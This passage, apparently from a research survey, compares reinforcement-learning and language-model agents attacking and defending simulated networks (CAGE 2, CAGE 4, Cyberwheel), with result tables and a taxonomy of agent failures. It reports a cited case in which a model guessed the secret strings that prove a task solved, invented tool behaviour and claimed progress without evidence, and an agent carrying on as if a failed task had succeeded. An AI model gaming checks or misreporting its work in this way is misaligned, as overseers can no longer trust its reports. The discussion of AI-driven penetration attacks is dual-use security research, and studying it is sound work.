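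LLM-BERT could have done worse on new addresses, because its small models learned from the training versions of the network. Its win rate barely changed, from 52.2% of episodes on one training version to 51.6% on the sixth version, which had new addresses, but its wins there took 29 steps instead of 13. It had trouble turning a good analysis into a good action on both familiar and new addresses.

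### Why the trained attackers failed

Lukáš and colleagues conclude that agents whose inputs depend on addresses fail when the addresses change. Their clearest case is the DDQN agent. They embedded states from the same network under four address ranges and found four separate clusters, so the agent represented situations that differed only in their addresses as unrelated. However, the paper reports a 100% win rate for this agent on its training versions in one place and a win rate of zero on a familiar version in another. If the zero is right, the agent had not learned a winning strategy that it could transfer to new addresses.

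The explanation doesn't fit the DQN agents well. They won 25.2% and 35.4% of episodes when trained and tested on the same version of the network, and both fell to between 2% and 3% when the addresses changed. But none of their 12 input numbers is an address, so renumbering the network shouldn't change their inputs. Something else must have lowered their win rates, and the experiment doesn't identify it. They were also weak on the version they trained on, having trained for 1,000 episodes per version.

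Conceptual Q-learning is the most informative result for RL. It uses a Q-table, the simplest learner in the field. Rigaki and colleagues had to keep the addresses fixed for their Q-table, but with a translator that removes addresses, a table won almost two thirds of episodes on the new version. Training took about 331,000 episodes, and one of the five runs stopped at 230,000 without reaching its target win rate of 95%. The translation also loses information. When several machines fit the same role, the translator picks one, typically at random, which may be why the agent's wins took about 50 steps, against 28 for ReAct.

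The comparison table in the paper makes the conceptual agent look closer to ReAct than it was, with average returns of 62.0 and 63.9. The 62.0 appears to be the agent's own training reward, which gives 1,000 points for a win, divided by ten. On the game's scale, a win is worth 100 points minus the steps taken and a loss about −100, so its average should be near

0.655 × (100 − 49.9) − 0.345 × 100 ≈ −2.

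To see how agents fail, Lukáš and colleagues recorded the type of action at each step. For step t and action type a they calculated

P(a, t) = (running episodes in which the agent chose a at step t) ÷ (episodes still running at step t),

once on a familiar version and once on the sixth. The random agent's pattern was about the same on both, because the rules force any attacker to discover hosts and data before it can steal anything. A difference between the two patterns therefore comes from the policy.

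On familiar addresses, the single-store DQN agent moved from discovery towards exploitation over about its first 18 steps, and then its mix of actions stopped changing. On new addresses, it kept looking for services until time ran out. The DDQN agent and Reptile also stayed in the early stages, while MAML got somewhat further. The conceptual agent moved from discovery to exploitation to theft on both familiar and new addresses, though it kept scanning for longer than ReAct did. ReAct followed the same order. Its wins came gradually on familiar addresses, but on new ones it won many episodes in a burst after about step 10. Lukáš and colleagues suggest that new addresses change the order in which options appear in the prompt, but they didn't test this.

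The later steps in these patterns describe only the episodes an agent had not yet won, because won episodes drop out of the calculation. For ReAct, those episodes are a small minority. An agent's pattern can also change without much change in its results. LLM-BERT mostly looked for services on the familiar version and attempted far more data theft on the new one, but it won about half its episodes on both.

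### Trained defenders on altered networks

Earlier transfer tests of RL defenders covered changes that Lukáš and colleagues left out. In 2022, *Beyond CAGE* tested six CAGE 2 defenders, without retraining, on three altered versions of the network. The first swapped the names and operating systems of user machines and changed the attacker's route between them. The second swapped two enterprise servers, and the third gave the attacker extra routes from the user machines to those servers. The table gives total scores over both attackers and all three episode lengths.

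| Defender | Original | User machines swapped | Servers swapped | Extra routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runner-up (37 PPO models) | −57.1 | −166.2 | −172.3 | −71.2 |
| PPO trained in stages on varied settings | −69.9 | −131.9 | −132.4 | −87.6 |
| Single tuned PPO model | −73.4 | −95.2 | −165.6 | −74.3 |
| Two-level PPO | −120.2 | −176.9 | −255.6 | −117.4 |

The runner-up in the competition lost about three times as many points after either swap, and fell behind a plainer PPO model that it had beaten comfortably. Each CAGE 2 input is tied to one machine, so the policies had learned which decoys work on which machine. After a swap, some of those decoys no longer suited the operating system. The extra routes did much less damage because the machines themselves hadn't changed. *Beyond CAGE* (Wolk et al.) describes the extra routes as the most realistic of the three changes, since a company usually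 knows its own machines but not every path between them.

The RL policies transferred poorly to the altered networks, losing most of their fine tuning, but they remained mostly useful. Even the worst RL result in the table is more than three times better than the Restore-only heuristic, which scored about −824 on the original network and stayed within a few per cent of that on the altered ones.

The same study also changed the opponent. Meander returns to a host it has already exploited only if the last attempt failed. RandomMeander may attack any known host again, which wastes many of its turns, and an idle defender loses fewer points to it than to Meander. Yet over 100 steps the runner-up's loss grew from 19.5 to 26.8 points and the tuned PPO model's from 22.8 to 37.5. RandomMeander was harder for them because it tried to retake hosts it had lost, which the attackers in training didn't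 do. The two-level defender's loss fell from 57.9 to 42.1 points, but it was still the weakest of the six.

Graph-based policies are the usual remedy for these problems. King and colleagues report that their graph models perform about as well as a two-level PPO agent against unseen attackers on CAGE 2. The graph has a clearer advantage on new networks than against new attackers.

Nyberg and Johnson measured that advantage on networks of different sizes. They trained graph policies on a 13-node version of CAGE 2 and tested them on seven versions with 10 to 16 nodes. The 16-node version is the original network, apparently including its routers. They also trained a specialised vector policy for each version. The specialised policies averaged a score of −78 and the best graph policy −113, against −2,104 for untrained policies. On the largest version, specialised policies lost no points in 49%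 of episodes, and no graph policy did so in more than 17%. But on the 11-node version, the specialised policy lost points in every episode, while one graph policy lost none in half of its episodes.

Saving training time, the usual argument for transfer, is a poor reason to want it on networks this small. Nyberg and Johnson needed about 4 minutes to train each specialised policy and 40 for each graph policy, so retraining for all seven networks took less time than training one policy that could play on all of them. A better reason is that retraining needs a simulator of the new network, and the owner of a changing network may not have an accurate one.

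Other RL designs have since handled differences in network size in similar ways. In *Entity-based Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Symes Thompson, 2024), the policy represents the network as a collection of separate objects and processes them with a Transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models. The policy showed some ability to defend networks of sizes it hadn't trained on. *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (2025) used copies of a single trained PPO agent to defend CAGE 4 segments that differ in layout and size. They defended better than the ordinary PPO agent the design was based on. On the attacking side, *NASimEmu* (2023) trained RL attackers on small networks and tested them on medium ones, then did the reverse. In both directions, a model that accepts any number of hosts beat a model with a fixed input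 size on the new networks.

Methods for steering an agent can also fail as the network grows. *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* extended CAGE 2 to networks of 16 to 61 hosts and compared two ways of steering a defender toward preferred behaviour. Building the preference into the training reward failed on the larger networks, while adjusting the trained policy's choices during play still worked.

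### All-RL and all-language-model attackers on three networks

None of these experiments put a language model on a much larger network. *No One Architecture Fits All* (Shaikh, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) did so with two kinds of attacker, each with a planner and an executor. The planner sets a subgoal made up of a tactic, a target zone and a level of risk. The planner and executor are both PPO policies in one kind of attacker, and both language models with no task training in the other.

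The RL attacker has three versions. The first makes a new plan every ten steps, the second does so sooner if the defender acts, and the third replans whenever it is worthwhile according to a learned rule. The language model attackers plan every ten steps. One uses gpt-oss-120b as planner and the smaller gpt-oss-20b as executor. The others use a single model for both roles, either Foundation-Sec (8 billion parameters) or DeepHat (7 billion), which both had extra training on security material.

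Shaikh and colleagues tested the six attackers on CAGE 4 against H-MARL Expert, and on Cyberwheel networks of 100 and 1,010 hosts against trained hierarchical defenders. Each attacker played 200 episodes in each of the three settings, making 3,600 episodes across all attackers. An episode counts as a success if the attacker disrupts at least one host. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which the attacker gained root access somewhere, followed by the percentage in which it succeeded.

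| Attacker | CAGE 4 | 100 hosts | 1,010 hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL, plan every ten steps | 76.5 / 68.5 | 89.0 / 81.0 | 3.5 / 0.0 |
| RL, plan on defender's action | 81.0 / 72.0 | 65.5 / 62.5 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| RL, learned timing | 81.5 / 78.5 | 60.0 / 51.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| gpt-oss | 100.0 / 2.0 | 55.0 / 33.5 | 44.5 / 19.5 |
| Foundation-Sec | 96.0 / 18.0 | 85.0 / 50.5 | 91.0 / 55.0 |
| DeepHat | 20.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |

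The best reinforcement learning attacker outperforms the best language model attacker on CAGE 4 (78.5% to 18.0%) and on 100 hosts (81.0% to 50.5%). On 1,010 hosts, the best reinforcement learning attacker scores 0.0% and the best language model attacker scores 55.0%.

All six attackers discovered hosts, scanned them and took over at least one in every episode, in all three settings. They differed in the last two stages, moving from a foothold to root and from root to disruption.

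On the 1,010-host network, the RL attackers discovered 21 to 50 hosts per episode on average but rarely got beyond their foothold, gaining root in at most 3.5% of episodes. Root was attainable on this network, since Foundation-Sec gained it in 91.0% of episodes. With 100 hosts, RL attackers did learn to escalate privileges, and the best of them disrupted a host in more than 90% of the episodes where it had root.

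On CAGE 4, the two stronger language models stopped one stage later, after gaining root. The gpt-oss attacker gained root in every episode but disrupted a host in only 2.0% of them. Foundation-Sec had the same problem to a lesser degree. The near-perfect root figures don't show that the models got past H-MARL Expert, because root on any host counts and Red starts in the contractor's zone, which has no defender. On Cyberwheel, the same two models went from root to disruption in 44% to 61% of cases. DeepHat took over an average of 7.81 hosts per episode on CAGE 4, more than any other attacker, but almost never escalated its privileges on any of them.

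### Do language models scale better?

Shaikh and colleagues' data support a narrower claim than the table may suggest. The data don't show that language models cope with large networks and RL doesn't, although the researchers come close to that conclusion when they recommend a capable, security-trained language model for large networks whose escalation step requires prior knowledge.

The larger network didn't help the language models. Foundation-Sec succeeded in 50.5% of episodes on 100 hosts and 55.0% on 1,010, a difference well within chance for 200 episodes each, and gpt-oss did worse on the larger network. The ranking of RL and language models reversed because RL's performance collapsed. Network size also has little to do with what counts as success, because an attacker needs to disrupt only one host and can escalate on a machine it already holds without moving to another. A model that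 has learned the order of steps, from foothold to root access to disruption, can succeed whether the network has ten hosts or a thousand.

The two Cyberwheel networks differ in more than the number of hosts. The larger one, with 1,010 hosts, has no connections between subnets, so an attacker can't leave the subnet where it starts, but it can on the smaller one. Episodes last 150 steps on the larger network and 100 on the smaller. The language models may also have faced weaker defenders on the larger network. PPO defenders weakened as Cyberwheel networks grew in a study by Doppalapudi and colleagues, which shares two authors with the study by Shaikh and colleagues, and the defenders here may have the same weakness. An experiment on scale would change only the number of hosts.

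Shaikh and colleagues appear to have trained the RL attackers separately on each network, so the 0.0% reflects a failure of training there, not of transfer. They don't report how long training lasted. An attacker that trained for longer, or started from the policy that worked on 100 hosts, might have learned to escalate.

The two environments also reward the RL attacker differently. On CAGE 4, the attacker gains whatever the defender loses, and the early stages of an attack earn nothing. On Cyberwheel, Shaikh and colleagues wrote a reward that gives points for each stage: 1 for reconnaissance, 2 for a port scan, 5 for discovering hosts, 10 for moving to another machine, 20 for escalation and 50 for disruption, plus a bonus for progress. They recommend RL when rewards are dense, meaning frequent along the way, and describe CAGE 4 as the densely rewarded environment. But by the formulas they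 report, Cyberwheel's reward is denser, and it directly rewards the escalation that the RL attackers never learned on 1,010 hosts. The same formula was enough on 100 hosts, so exploration and training time are more likely causes, though Shaikh and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test other rewards.

The RL results also vary widely between policies. When Shaikh and colleagues scrambled the planner's subgoals on CAGE 4, the executor's action counts didn't change at all. The planner had no effect there, so the three RL rows for CAGE 4 amount to three separately trained executors, with scores from 68.5% to 78.5%. On 100 hosts, the three versions score from 51.0% to 81.0%. The weakest is level with Foundation-Sec, so RL's lead on that network depends on which policy is used.

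The language model results also depend on which model was used. DeepHat had security training, like Foundation-Sec, and succeeded in none of its 600 episodes. On 1,010 hosts, the three language models scored 0.0%, 19.5% and 55.0%, so a claim about "language models" at that size is a claim about the best of the three. All three are small by current standards, except for the gpt-oss planner, which was paired with a much smaller executor. This experiment doesn't show whether a stronger model would overcome the failure on CAGE 4, so 18.0% isn't a ceiling for language models, just as 0.0% isn't one for RL. The attackers on CAGE 4 used between 102,000 and 217,000 tokens (word fragments) per episode, and the two that used the most succeeded least.

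### How much of the premise survives

RL agents transfer poorly when their policies tie each input to a particular machine or address, as most CAGE 2 entries do. Such policies lose much of their score when machines swap places, and they can't run when the number of machines changes. Describing the network with role names, graphs or lists of objects removes much of the problem, but these encodings lose some performance on the original network, need more training or rely on hand-written rules. New opponents remain a weakness that no change of encoding directly addresses, though the losses on CAGE 2 were modest in points.

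Lukáš and colleagues compared a language model with trained attackers on an unfamiliar network, but they left out graph and object-based policies, which they acknowledge would have been a stronger test. The studies of graph policies did not include a language model. On present evidence, a language model is the safer choice for an attacker that gets no practice and meets no defender, but how it compares with a well-built RL policy under the same network change is unknown.

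Pretraining doesn't guarantee adaptation to a changing network either. *Learning Adaptive Defense Strategies* (2026) examines a simpler task, in which a defender divides limited protection over a network whose structure keeps changing. It measures exploitability, roughly how much an attacker can gain by responding as well as possible to the defender's division. Without fine-tuning, no language model, proprietary ones included, did as well as spreading the protection evenly. The models also failed to tell which removals from the network change the best division. All six open models improved after fine-tuning on the task and learned to make this distinction. The task requires numbers rather than a sequence of actions, so the results are weak evidence of how a model would play CAGE 4. They do show that a language model can read a description of a changed network without working out what the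 change means for its defence.

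## How language model agents fail, and which designs reduce the failures

An agent can get a return of −200 in CAGE 2 because it never noticed the intruder or because it noticed and kept waiting. These failures need different remedies, and to tell them apart a researcher has to read the trace, the step-by-step record of what the agent observed, wrote and did. Two studies from May 2026 rely heavily on traces. One follows language model attackers on a network of real machines, and the other measures which changes to a language model defender reduce its losses.

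### Five kinds of failure

The short traces here are made-up examples that follow the rules of CAGE 2.

A state-tracking error is a mismatch between the agent's account of the network and what it has already seen or done. For example, the agent orders a Remove on User2 at step 5, and the next observation still lists the suspicious process. At step 8 the agent nevertheless writes that User2 is clean and turns to Enterprise0. If Red had instead returned to User2 without leaving any trace in the observations, the agent would also be wrong, but better record-keeping couldn't have prevented the mistake.

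An invented observation is evidence that the agent cites but never received. For example, at step 11 an Analyse action on Enterprise2 returns only the server's normal processes, but the agent writes that it found a connection to an outside address and restores the server unnecessarily. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for such errors, likewise has separate classes for actions that contradict the instructions, the execution history and the observations. The misread messages in CAGE 4 are a borderline case, because the agent misinterpreted a real observation.

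*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a model that, in real cyber tests, guessed the secret strings that prove a task is solved, made up the behaviour of tools and claimed progress without evidence. It kept doing this after the system had clearly rejected its answer.

An invalid action is an output that the environment can't execute. For example, at step 3 the agent outputs "Isolate User3". CAGE 2 has no such command, so the program substitutes Sleep, and the agent does nothing against Red in that step.

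A repeated action is a command that the agent issues again although nothing relevant has changed. A second Analyse after a new alert doesn't count. At steps 14, 15 and 16, the agent orders Remove on Enterprise1, where Red already has root. The simulator accepts each order, but none can work, because Remove can clear a foothold but not root access.

Excessive waiting is when the agent has enough evidence to act but keeps watching or preparing instead. For example, at step 9 an Analyse action shows an intruder's process on Enterprise0. The agent plants a decoy there, monitors the network for a step, and then analyses the host again. By then, Red has root access and has moved on.

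One episode can contain several of these failures. For example, an agent may repeat a failed Remove because it has lost track of the first attempt, so the repetition results from a state-tracking error. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) also attaches several labels to one failed run, because the underlying cause determines the remedy. If an agent plans badly because it has forgotten a constraint, an explicit record of constraints will help it more than further training in planning.

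### Memory, noise and long episodes

A language model keeps nothing between calls except the text the program puts in its prompt. The CAGE 4 defender of Castro and colleagues received only the current observation and the result of its last action. With such a prompt, the agent in the User2 example has no record at step 8 that its Remove failed at step 5. It may take a quiet observation as proof that the host is clean, or order the same Remove again.

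Giving the model the whole transcript causes other problems. According to *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026), long engagements fill a single agent's prompt with irrelevant output until its reasoning degrades. The model must also infer the current state from past events, and its errors build up. *RefactorBench* (2025) tested this with a simulated web agent that had to track 15 categories of user preferences. Over 125 runs, errors in the accumulated state grew roughly in proportion to the number of actions.

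Noisy observations make it harder for an agent to keep track of the network's state. CAGE 2's raw observation is a long dictionary of each host's processes, connections and services that doesn't mark which entries are normal. A harmless short-lived connection can look like an intrusion, and some exploits leave no trace. The agent can judge an observation only by comparing it with earlier ones.

Errors also have more chances to occur in a longer episode. Suppose an agent misjudges the state on 2% of steps and never recovers from a mistake. The chance that it gets through an episode without one is

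0.98³⁰ ≈ 55% for 30 steps, and 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 13% for 100 steps.

This model is pessimistic, since a defender can often correct a mistake with a later Analyse or Restore. Wang and colleagues found a related pattern outside cyber environments, in more than 3,100 runs of GPT-5 variants and Claude models on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. Planning and memory failures became dominant as the tasks got longer. A language model labelled the failures, and on a test set of 40 runs it agreed with human labels better than the human annotators agreed with each other.

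### What a fixed list of actions prevents

An RL defender can't produce an invalid action in the sense used here, because it picks from the simulator's list of commands. It also can't cite a process that doesn't exist, because its only input is the vector from the wrapper program. It can still respond badly to that vector.

An action mask goes further by ruling out commands that can't currently work, which removes many repetitions. However, someone has to write the mask's rule, and applying it requires knowing the current state. A mask that forbids Remove on a host under root control does part of the state tracking that a language model has to do itself. RL agents without such help also get stuck, as the deep Q-learning attacker in NetSecGame did when it kept looking for services until time ran out. Training discourages RL agents from waiting where the reward penalises it, whereas most of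 the language models in these experiments were never shown the reward.

Programs around a language model can supply similar protection by checking each reply and asking again if it fails the check. This works only if the model can follow the format. *Autonomous Adversary* (Mamun, Gaber and colleagues, 2026) had to leave GPT-4o-mini out of its tests of attackers because the model consistently failed to write commands in the required structure. The same model played all five defenders in the main CAGE 4 comparison.

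Some mismatches in a trace come from a bug in the environment. Emerson and colleagues found a decoy bug in the original CAGE 2 that can make an agent seem to contradict the observation even when it correctly remembers which decoys it planted.

### Retries that change nothing

Mamun and colleagues ran their attackers on an isolated Windows network of several machines, arranged like a company's. The attacker starts with a foothold and must find a route, obtain an administrator's credentials, move to the target machine, read a protected file and clean up. The simpler scenario has nine tasks, and the harder one has ten, with several moves between machines. One copy of the model plans, an agent executes the commands, and another copy judges whether each task met its success criterion. The confirmed results then go into the planner's memory.

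In the first scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 each finished all nine tasks when a human expert supplied the plan. When the models wrote their own plans or worked fully autonomously, they split the same objective into anywhere from 9 to 20 tasks, so their completion rates can't be compared directly. In the autonomous runs, Sonnet completed 16 of 20 tasks and GPT-5.1 completed 2 of 10.

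Retrying often helped. One set-up task took four attempts, and the last one worked because the agent had rebuilt its command in a different form. In other runs, successive attempts differed only superficially and failed in the same way. In the clearest case, Sonnet, working autonomously, tried three methods of obtaining administrator credentials five times each and never produced the evidence the judge required. This task used about 260,000 tokens, twice what the same model used for the entire nine-task chain with an expert's plan.

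The agents also repeated finished work after making partial progress, without reliably reusing what they had already obtained. They did this most in the autonomous mode. Mamun and colleagues describe the behaviour but do not report how often it occurred.

Another Sonnet run failed in the opposite way, by moving on too early. It spent 29 minutes and 133,000 tokens searching for credentials, and the judge marked the task as not done. The agent continued as if it had succeeded, reusing an older password on a machine that didn't accept it. The judge's verdict contained the correct information, so the agent made a state-tracking error even though the system had a memory.

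The memory design may have contributed in the autonomous mode, where the model writes several descriptions of the hosts, accounts and privileges on the network, and ordinary code merges them. The code gives observed facts priority over inferred ones, which Mamun and colleagues regard as conservative, but it also keeps the highest confidence score each entry has received. If the model once records a wrong fact with high confidence, the score stays high even if the model later records the fact with less confidence.

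These traces are good evidence that strong models of late 2025 fail in these ways, but weak evidence of how often they do. The published results are the best of several runs for each setting. The judge was the same model as the attacker, and the researchers checked its verdicts by hand only in the expert-planned runs. An unfinished task also doesn't always mean a failed attack. One Opus run never obtained the credentials it had planned to use but reached the file by another route.

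The expert's plan reduced drift, since the agent no longer had to decide what to do next or when a task was complete. Execution was still unreliable, and in the harder scenario the best runs with an expert's plan finished only six of the ten tasks.

Huang, Dave and colleagues (2025) also identified missing stop conditions as a cause of failure in *From Capabilities to Performance*, an earlier study of penetration testing (authorised attacks on a system to find its weaknesses). They traced 68% of looping failures to prompt sequences without an explicit stop condition and 22% to components that didn't share information. They attributed invented or malformed commands mainly to unclear instructions (57%).

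Huang and colleagues also tried remedies on three agents made of several components. The weakest, AutoAttacker, completed 25.9% of its subtasks at first. They attribute gains of 12.3 percentage points to shared memory, 15.6 to structured messages between components, 14.1 to a gate against redundant actions, 27.1 to replanning after failure, and 5.0 to real-time monitoring. For all three agents, the starting rate and the five gains add up to exactly 100%. Separate tests of each remedy would be very unlikely to produce these totals. The researchers seem to have added the remedies one after another, in which case the gain credited to each depends on the order.

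### A state record kept by ordinary code

Bogdanov, Lung and colleagues (2026), in *Context, Reasoning, and Hierarchy*, tested language model defenders in CAGE 2, a simulator with exact scores, and varied one factor at a time. Each episode lasts 30 steps against a scripted attacker. The six models come from the Grok, Llama, Devstral, Qwen and Gemini families, and the paper labels the two Gemini models G2.5FL and G3FP. Each model played in twelve configurations, usually for 50 episodes per configuration, or 25 for G3FP. The experiment used 3,475 episodes and 283.9 million tokens in total.

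The agent gets a one-sentence role and a glossary of five action types, but no description of the network's layout, the attacker or the value of each host. Each step starts with a new call to the model, so the model sees earlier steps only in text that the program inserts. If a reply isn't a valid action, the program returns the error and prompts the model again, up to three times, and then uses the Monitor action. Six of the twelve configurations vary the inserted text, which can include the raw observation, a status summary and a log of past actions.

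Ordinary code produces the status summary without calling a language model. At the first step, the program stores every host's processes and services as a baseline. It compares each new observation with the baseline and ignores short-lived connections, which cause false alarms. If an unfamiliar process appears on Enterprise1, the program marks the host as changed. If the agent then orders a Remove, the status becomes unknown, because the command may have failed. A Restore returns the status to baseline. When the agent plants a decoy, the program adds the decoy's process to that host's baseline so that it doesn't look like an intruder.

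The model receives a list of only the hosts that are not at baseline, with each host's status and the actions already taken there. When every host is at baseline, a single sentence replaces the list. The log of past actions combines quiet steps and keeps the agent's earlier reasons for intervening.

The table shows mean returns for six of the configurations. The "self-critique" column is for a single agent with the status and log plus all the reasoning aids. The two right-hand columns are for teams that use the same status and log.

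| Model | Raw observation | Raw and status | Status and log | Self-critique | Team | Team with self-critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | −98.4 | −47.0 | −112.9 | −42.9 | −24.0 | −40.4 |
| Llama | −214.7 | −51.4 | −57.1 | −100.8 | −69.5 | −108.0 |
| Devstral | −155.1 | −72.6 | −79.3 | −40.9 | −37.8 | −127.4 |
| Qwen | −218.2 | −63.1 | −61.5 | −55.6 | −28.6 | −30.1 |
| G2.5FL | −214.7 | −200.0 | −208.7 | −157.0 | −183.1 | −186.4 |
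| G3FP | −96.8 | −113.7 | −52.0 | −29.9 | −16.1 | −23.6 |

With only the raw observation, Llama did about as badly as an agent that does nothing for the whole episode. Adding the status summary cut its loss by 76%, from 214.7 points to 51.4, and the share of episodes in which it lost more than 150 points fell from 96% to zero. The summary also cut losses for Qwen, Devstral and Grok by 52% to 71%.

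The two Gemini models gained little or nothing from this change. G3FP's average loss grew by 17 points, though the 95% interval for the difference includes zero. G3FP did much better with the status and log but without the raw observation. Grok did worse with the status and log than with raw observations alone. Every model improved with some form of structured text, but Bogdanov and colleagues picked the best form for each model after seeing the results, so the experiment doesn't identify one prompt that suits all of them.

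G2.5FL had heavy losses in all twelve configurations. Bogdanov and colleagues suspect that it can't reliably produce the structured output the system needs. That would also explain why, with raw observations, it used 68,100 tokens per episode, against 8,000 to 22,200 for the others, since the program may have kept rejecting its replies. The program plays Monitor after repeated invalid replies, so an agent whose replies kept failing would watch the attack without responding.

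### Delegation to bounded sub-agents

In the team configurations, a planner still makes the final choice but can consult two sub-agents, neither of which can act on the network. The Analyst examines one host and returns a short assessment in a fixed format, with a severity and a list of anomalies. The ActionChooser receives the planner's description of a threat and returns up to three ranked actions for a single host. The ranked list works similarly to an action mask, since the planner is instructed to copy one of the suggestions word for word.

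For four models, the team without self-critique did best of all twelve configurations. G3FP's team averaged −16.1, the best result in the study, and its worst episode was −20.5. Llama and G2.5FL did better as single agents.

The reported gains from delegation are partly due to the baseline. Bogdanov and colleagues compare each team with a single agent that receives the status and log. Grok's team gained 88.9 points over that agent, but this was Grok's worst single-agent setting. Compared with a single agent that receives the raw observation and status, Grok's team gained 23 points, which is still about half of the remaining loss.

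The explanation is also uncertain. Bogdanov and colleagues credit the division of labour, in which narrow questions and fixed formats replace one open-ended decision. But the Analyst can look up a host's current processes and its baseline, while the single agent with the status and log mostly learns that the host has changed. The team therefore has access to more information as well as more structure. None of the twelve configurations gives a single agent the same two look-up tools, which would separate the effects.

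### The deliberation cascade

A common way to improve a model's answer is to ask the model to question it. The program gives an agent three tools for raising a question, criticising its reasoning and writing an improved version. Each tool returns the agent's own text with a request to continue, so the agent gets no new evidence about the network. The fullest version also gives step-by-step instructions for reasoning. It helped five of the six single agents compared with giving them the status and log, but Llama's loss grew from 57.1 to 100.8 points.

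When Bogdanov and colleagues gave the three tools to the planner and both sub-agents, the average return fell for all six models, and the teams used 1.8 to 2.7 times as many tokens. They call this a deliberation cascade. Devstral's average return fell the most, from −37.8 to −127.4, and the share of its episodes that lost more than 150 points rose from 2% to 44%. The 95% intervals for the paired differences exclude zero for Grok, Llama, Devstral and G3FP, but the drops for Qwen and G2.5FL could be due to chance.

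In two Devstral episodes with the same starting conditions, the ordinary team finished with −13.3 and the self-critical team with −211.2.

| In the episode | Ordinary team | Team with self-critique |
|---|---|---|
| Restore actions | 12 | 1 |
| Remove actions | 5 | 0 |
| Decoys planted | 0 | 13 |
| Analyst consulted | 14 times | 5 times |
| First Restore | step 4 | step 25 |
| Steps losing 13 points or more | 0 | 16 |

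The teams began to diverge at step 7, when both detected changes on Enterprise0 and User4. The ordinary team analysed the suspicious hosts and restored them. The self-critical team, whose self-critique focused on which move was most strategic, planted decoys. Red had taken the operational server by step 15, and the 16 high-penalty steps that followed account for at least 208 of the 211.2 points lost.

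At step 18 the planner considered whether to monitor the network or analyse User4 again. After questioning, criticising and improving its reasoning, it chose monitoring and told the ActionChooser that the threat was low. The ActionChooser then went through its own cycle and ranked Monitor first and Restore last. Bogdanov and colleagues attribute this pattern to accumulating caution. Each agent adds reasonable qualifications to its answer, and the next agent can't tell whether they reflect real doubt about the network or just the habit of self-criticism.

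The team in that trace waited too long out of caution, and it also made a state-tracking error. The operational server was causing nearly all the loss, but the planner discussed only User4 and didn't consult the Analyst. The agents also couldn't see the reward, so they weren't told that they were losing 13.1 points a step.

The action glossary may have made the waiting worse. It lists a "very high penalty" for Restore, though the action loses 1 point in CAGE 2. Both teams read the same glossary, so the wording alone doesn't explain the difference between them, but agents that repeatedly weigh the drawbacks of each action will give more weight to an overstated drawback. Castro and colleagues suspected a similar effect from their own prompt.

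The paper's main text also describes the ordinary team as having self-critique off for all three agents, but an appendix seems to show the planner's switches on. The Devstral trace matches the main text, because the ordinary team's planner made no self-critique calls.

### Return per token

Bogdanov and colleagues also calculate how much each configuration gains for the tokens it uses:

return per thousand tokens = (mean return − mean return with the raw observation) ÷ thousands of tokens per episode.

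With the raw observation and status, Llama used 12,300 tokens per episode, so its value is

(−51.4 − (−214.7)) ÷ 12.3 = 163.3 ÷ 12.3 ≈ 13.3 points.

Llama's team scored only 1.7 because it used 87,700 tokens and gained less. The status summary is worth adding, since for Llama it added 3,500 tokens to an episode and required no extra calls.

The formula isn't enough to choose a defender, however. G3FP's single agent with the status and log earns 2.5 points per thousand tokens and its team earns 1.4, but the team loses 16.1 points per episode, compared with 52.0 for the single agent. An operator who cares about the network would choose the team despite the extra 38,400 tokens.

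### How far the results carry

All of these results come from one network of 13 hosts and one scripted attacker that doesn't react to the defender. *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms* (2025) describes the usual CAGE 2 evaluation as using three rule-based attackers. The choice of attacker matters especially for the deliberation cascade. Bogdanov and colleagues take their reference scores from games against B-line, where any delay hurts the defender's score. Over 30 steps against the slower Meander, even a defender that always sleeps does better than the Restore-only heuristic. A cautious team would look much better in that game, and the cascade might shrink or disappear.

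Another limit is the choice of models, which Bogdanov and colleagues describe as mid-tier and efficiency-focused. They expect that larger models may respond differently. A stronger model might handle the raw observation without help, or notice that its sub-agents' doubts are unfounded. The models may also have known the benchmark from pretraining. The prompt never names CAGE 2, but it uses host names from the public code, such as User4 and Op_Server0.

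The best average, −16.1, is still well behind the competition winner's −3.47 and the organisers' PPO baseline, which scored −8.75 against B-line. Both of those policies had trained on the reward. Devstral's good episode suggests that Restores explain some of the remaining gap, because the team's 12 Restores accounted for 12 of the 13.3 points it lost. The winning RL entry avoided most of that penalty by removing intruders before they gained root, which takes timing that is hard to learn without playing the game.

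### Is the state record a fix or part of the solution?

One can see the state record as a repair for a known weakness. The program that keeps it uses only what the agent has observed and done, and it recommends no action. RL defenders get comparable help from a wrapper that turns the raw dictionary into a few bits per host, and H-MARL Expert's wrapper also keeps a history of alerts. On this view, a language model that has to read the raw dictionary has a harder task than the RL policy it competes with.

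The record also reflects its designers' decisions about which fields to compare and which to ignore, and it includes their description of what Restore and Remove do to a host's status. Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge that these choices may influence the agent's reasoning. With them, the record comes close to detecting the intruder in CAGE 2. The official evaluation has no simulated users, so if Bogdanov and colleagues kept that setting, a new process on a host is either one of Blue's decoys, which the program has already accounted for, or the work of Red.

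The results roughly separate the effect of memory from that of detection. The log of past actions is closer to pure memory, although it also notes steps on which the program found no change. Adding the log to the raw observation improved Llama's return by 77 points, compared with 163 for the status summary. The gains were 125 and 155 for Qwen, 21 and 83 for Devstral, and 9 and 51 for Grok. Memory accounts for most of Qwen's gain but less than half of the gain for the other three models, where much of the improvement probably comes from the comparison with a baseline.

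A contest between a language model and an RL policy on CAGE 2 can fairly give both a designer's summary of the network. But the record weakens the argument that language models need little preparation, because it is preparation for one environment. The record also relies on a trustworthy first observation. On a company network, users install software and administrators change services, so a fixed baseline would soon mark harmless machines as changed. If the intruder was there before the defender, the baseline would include the intruder's changes.

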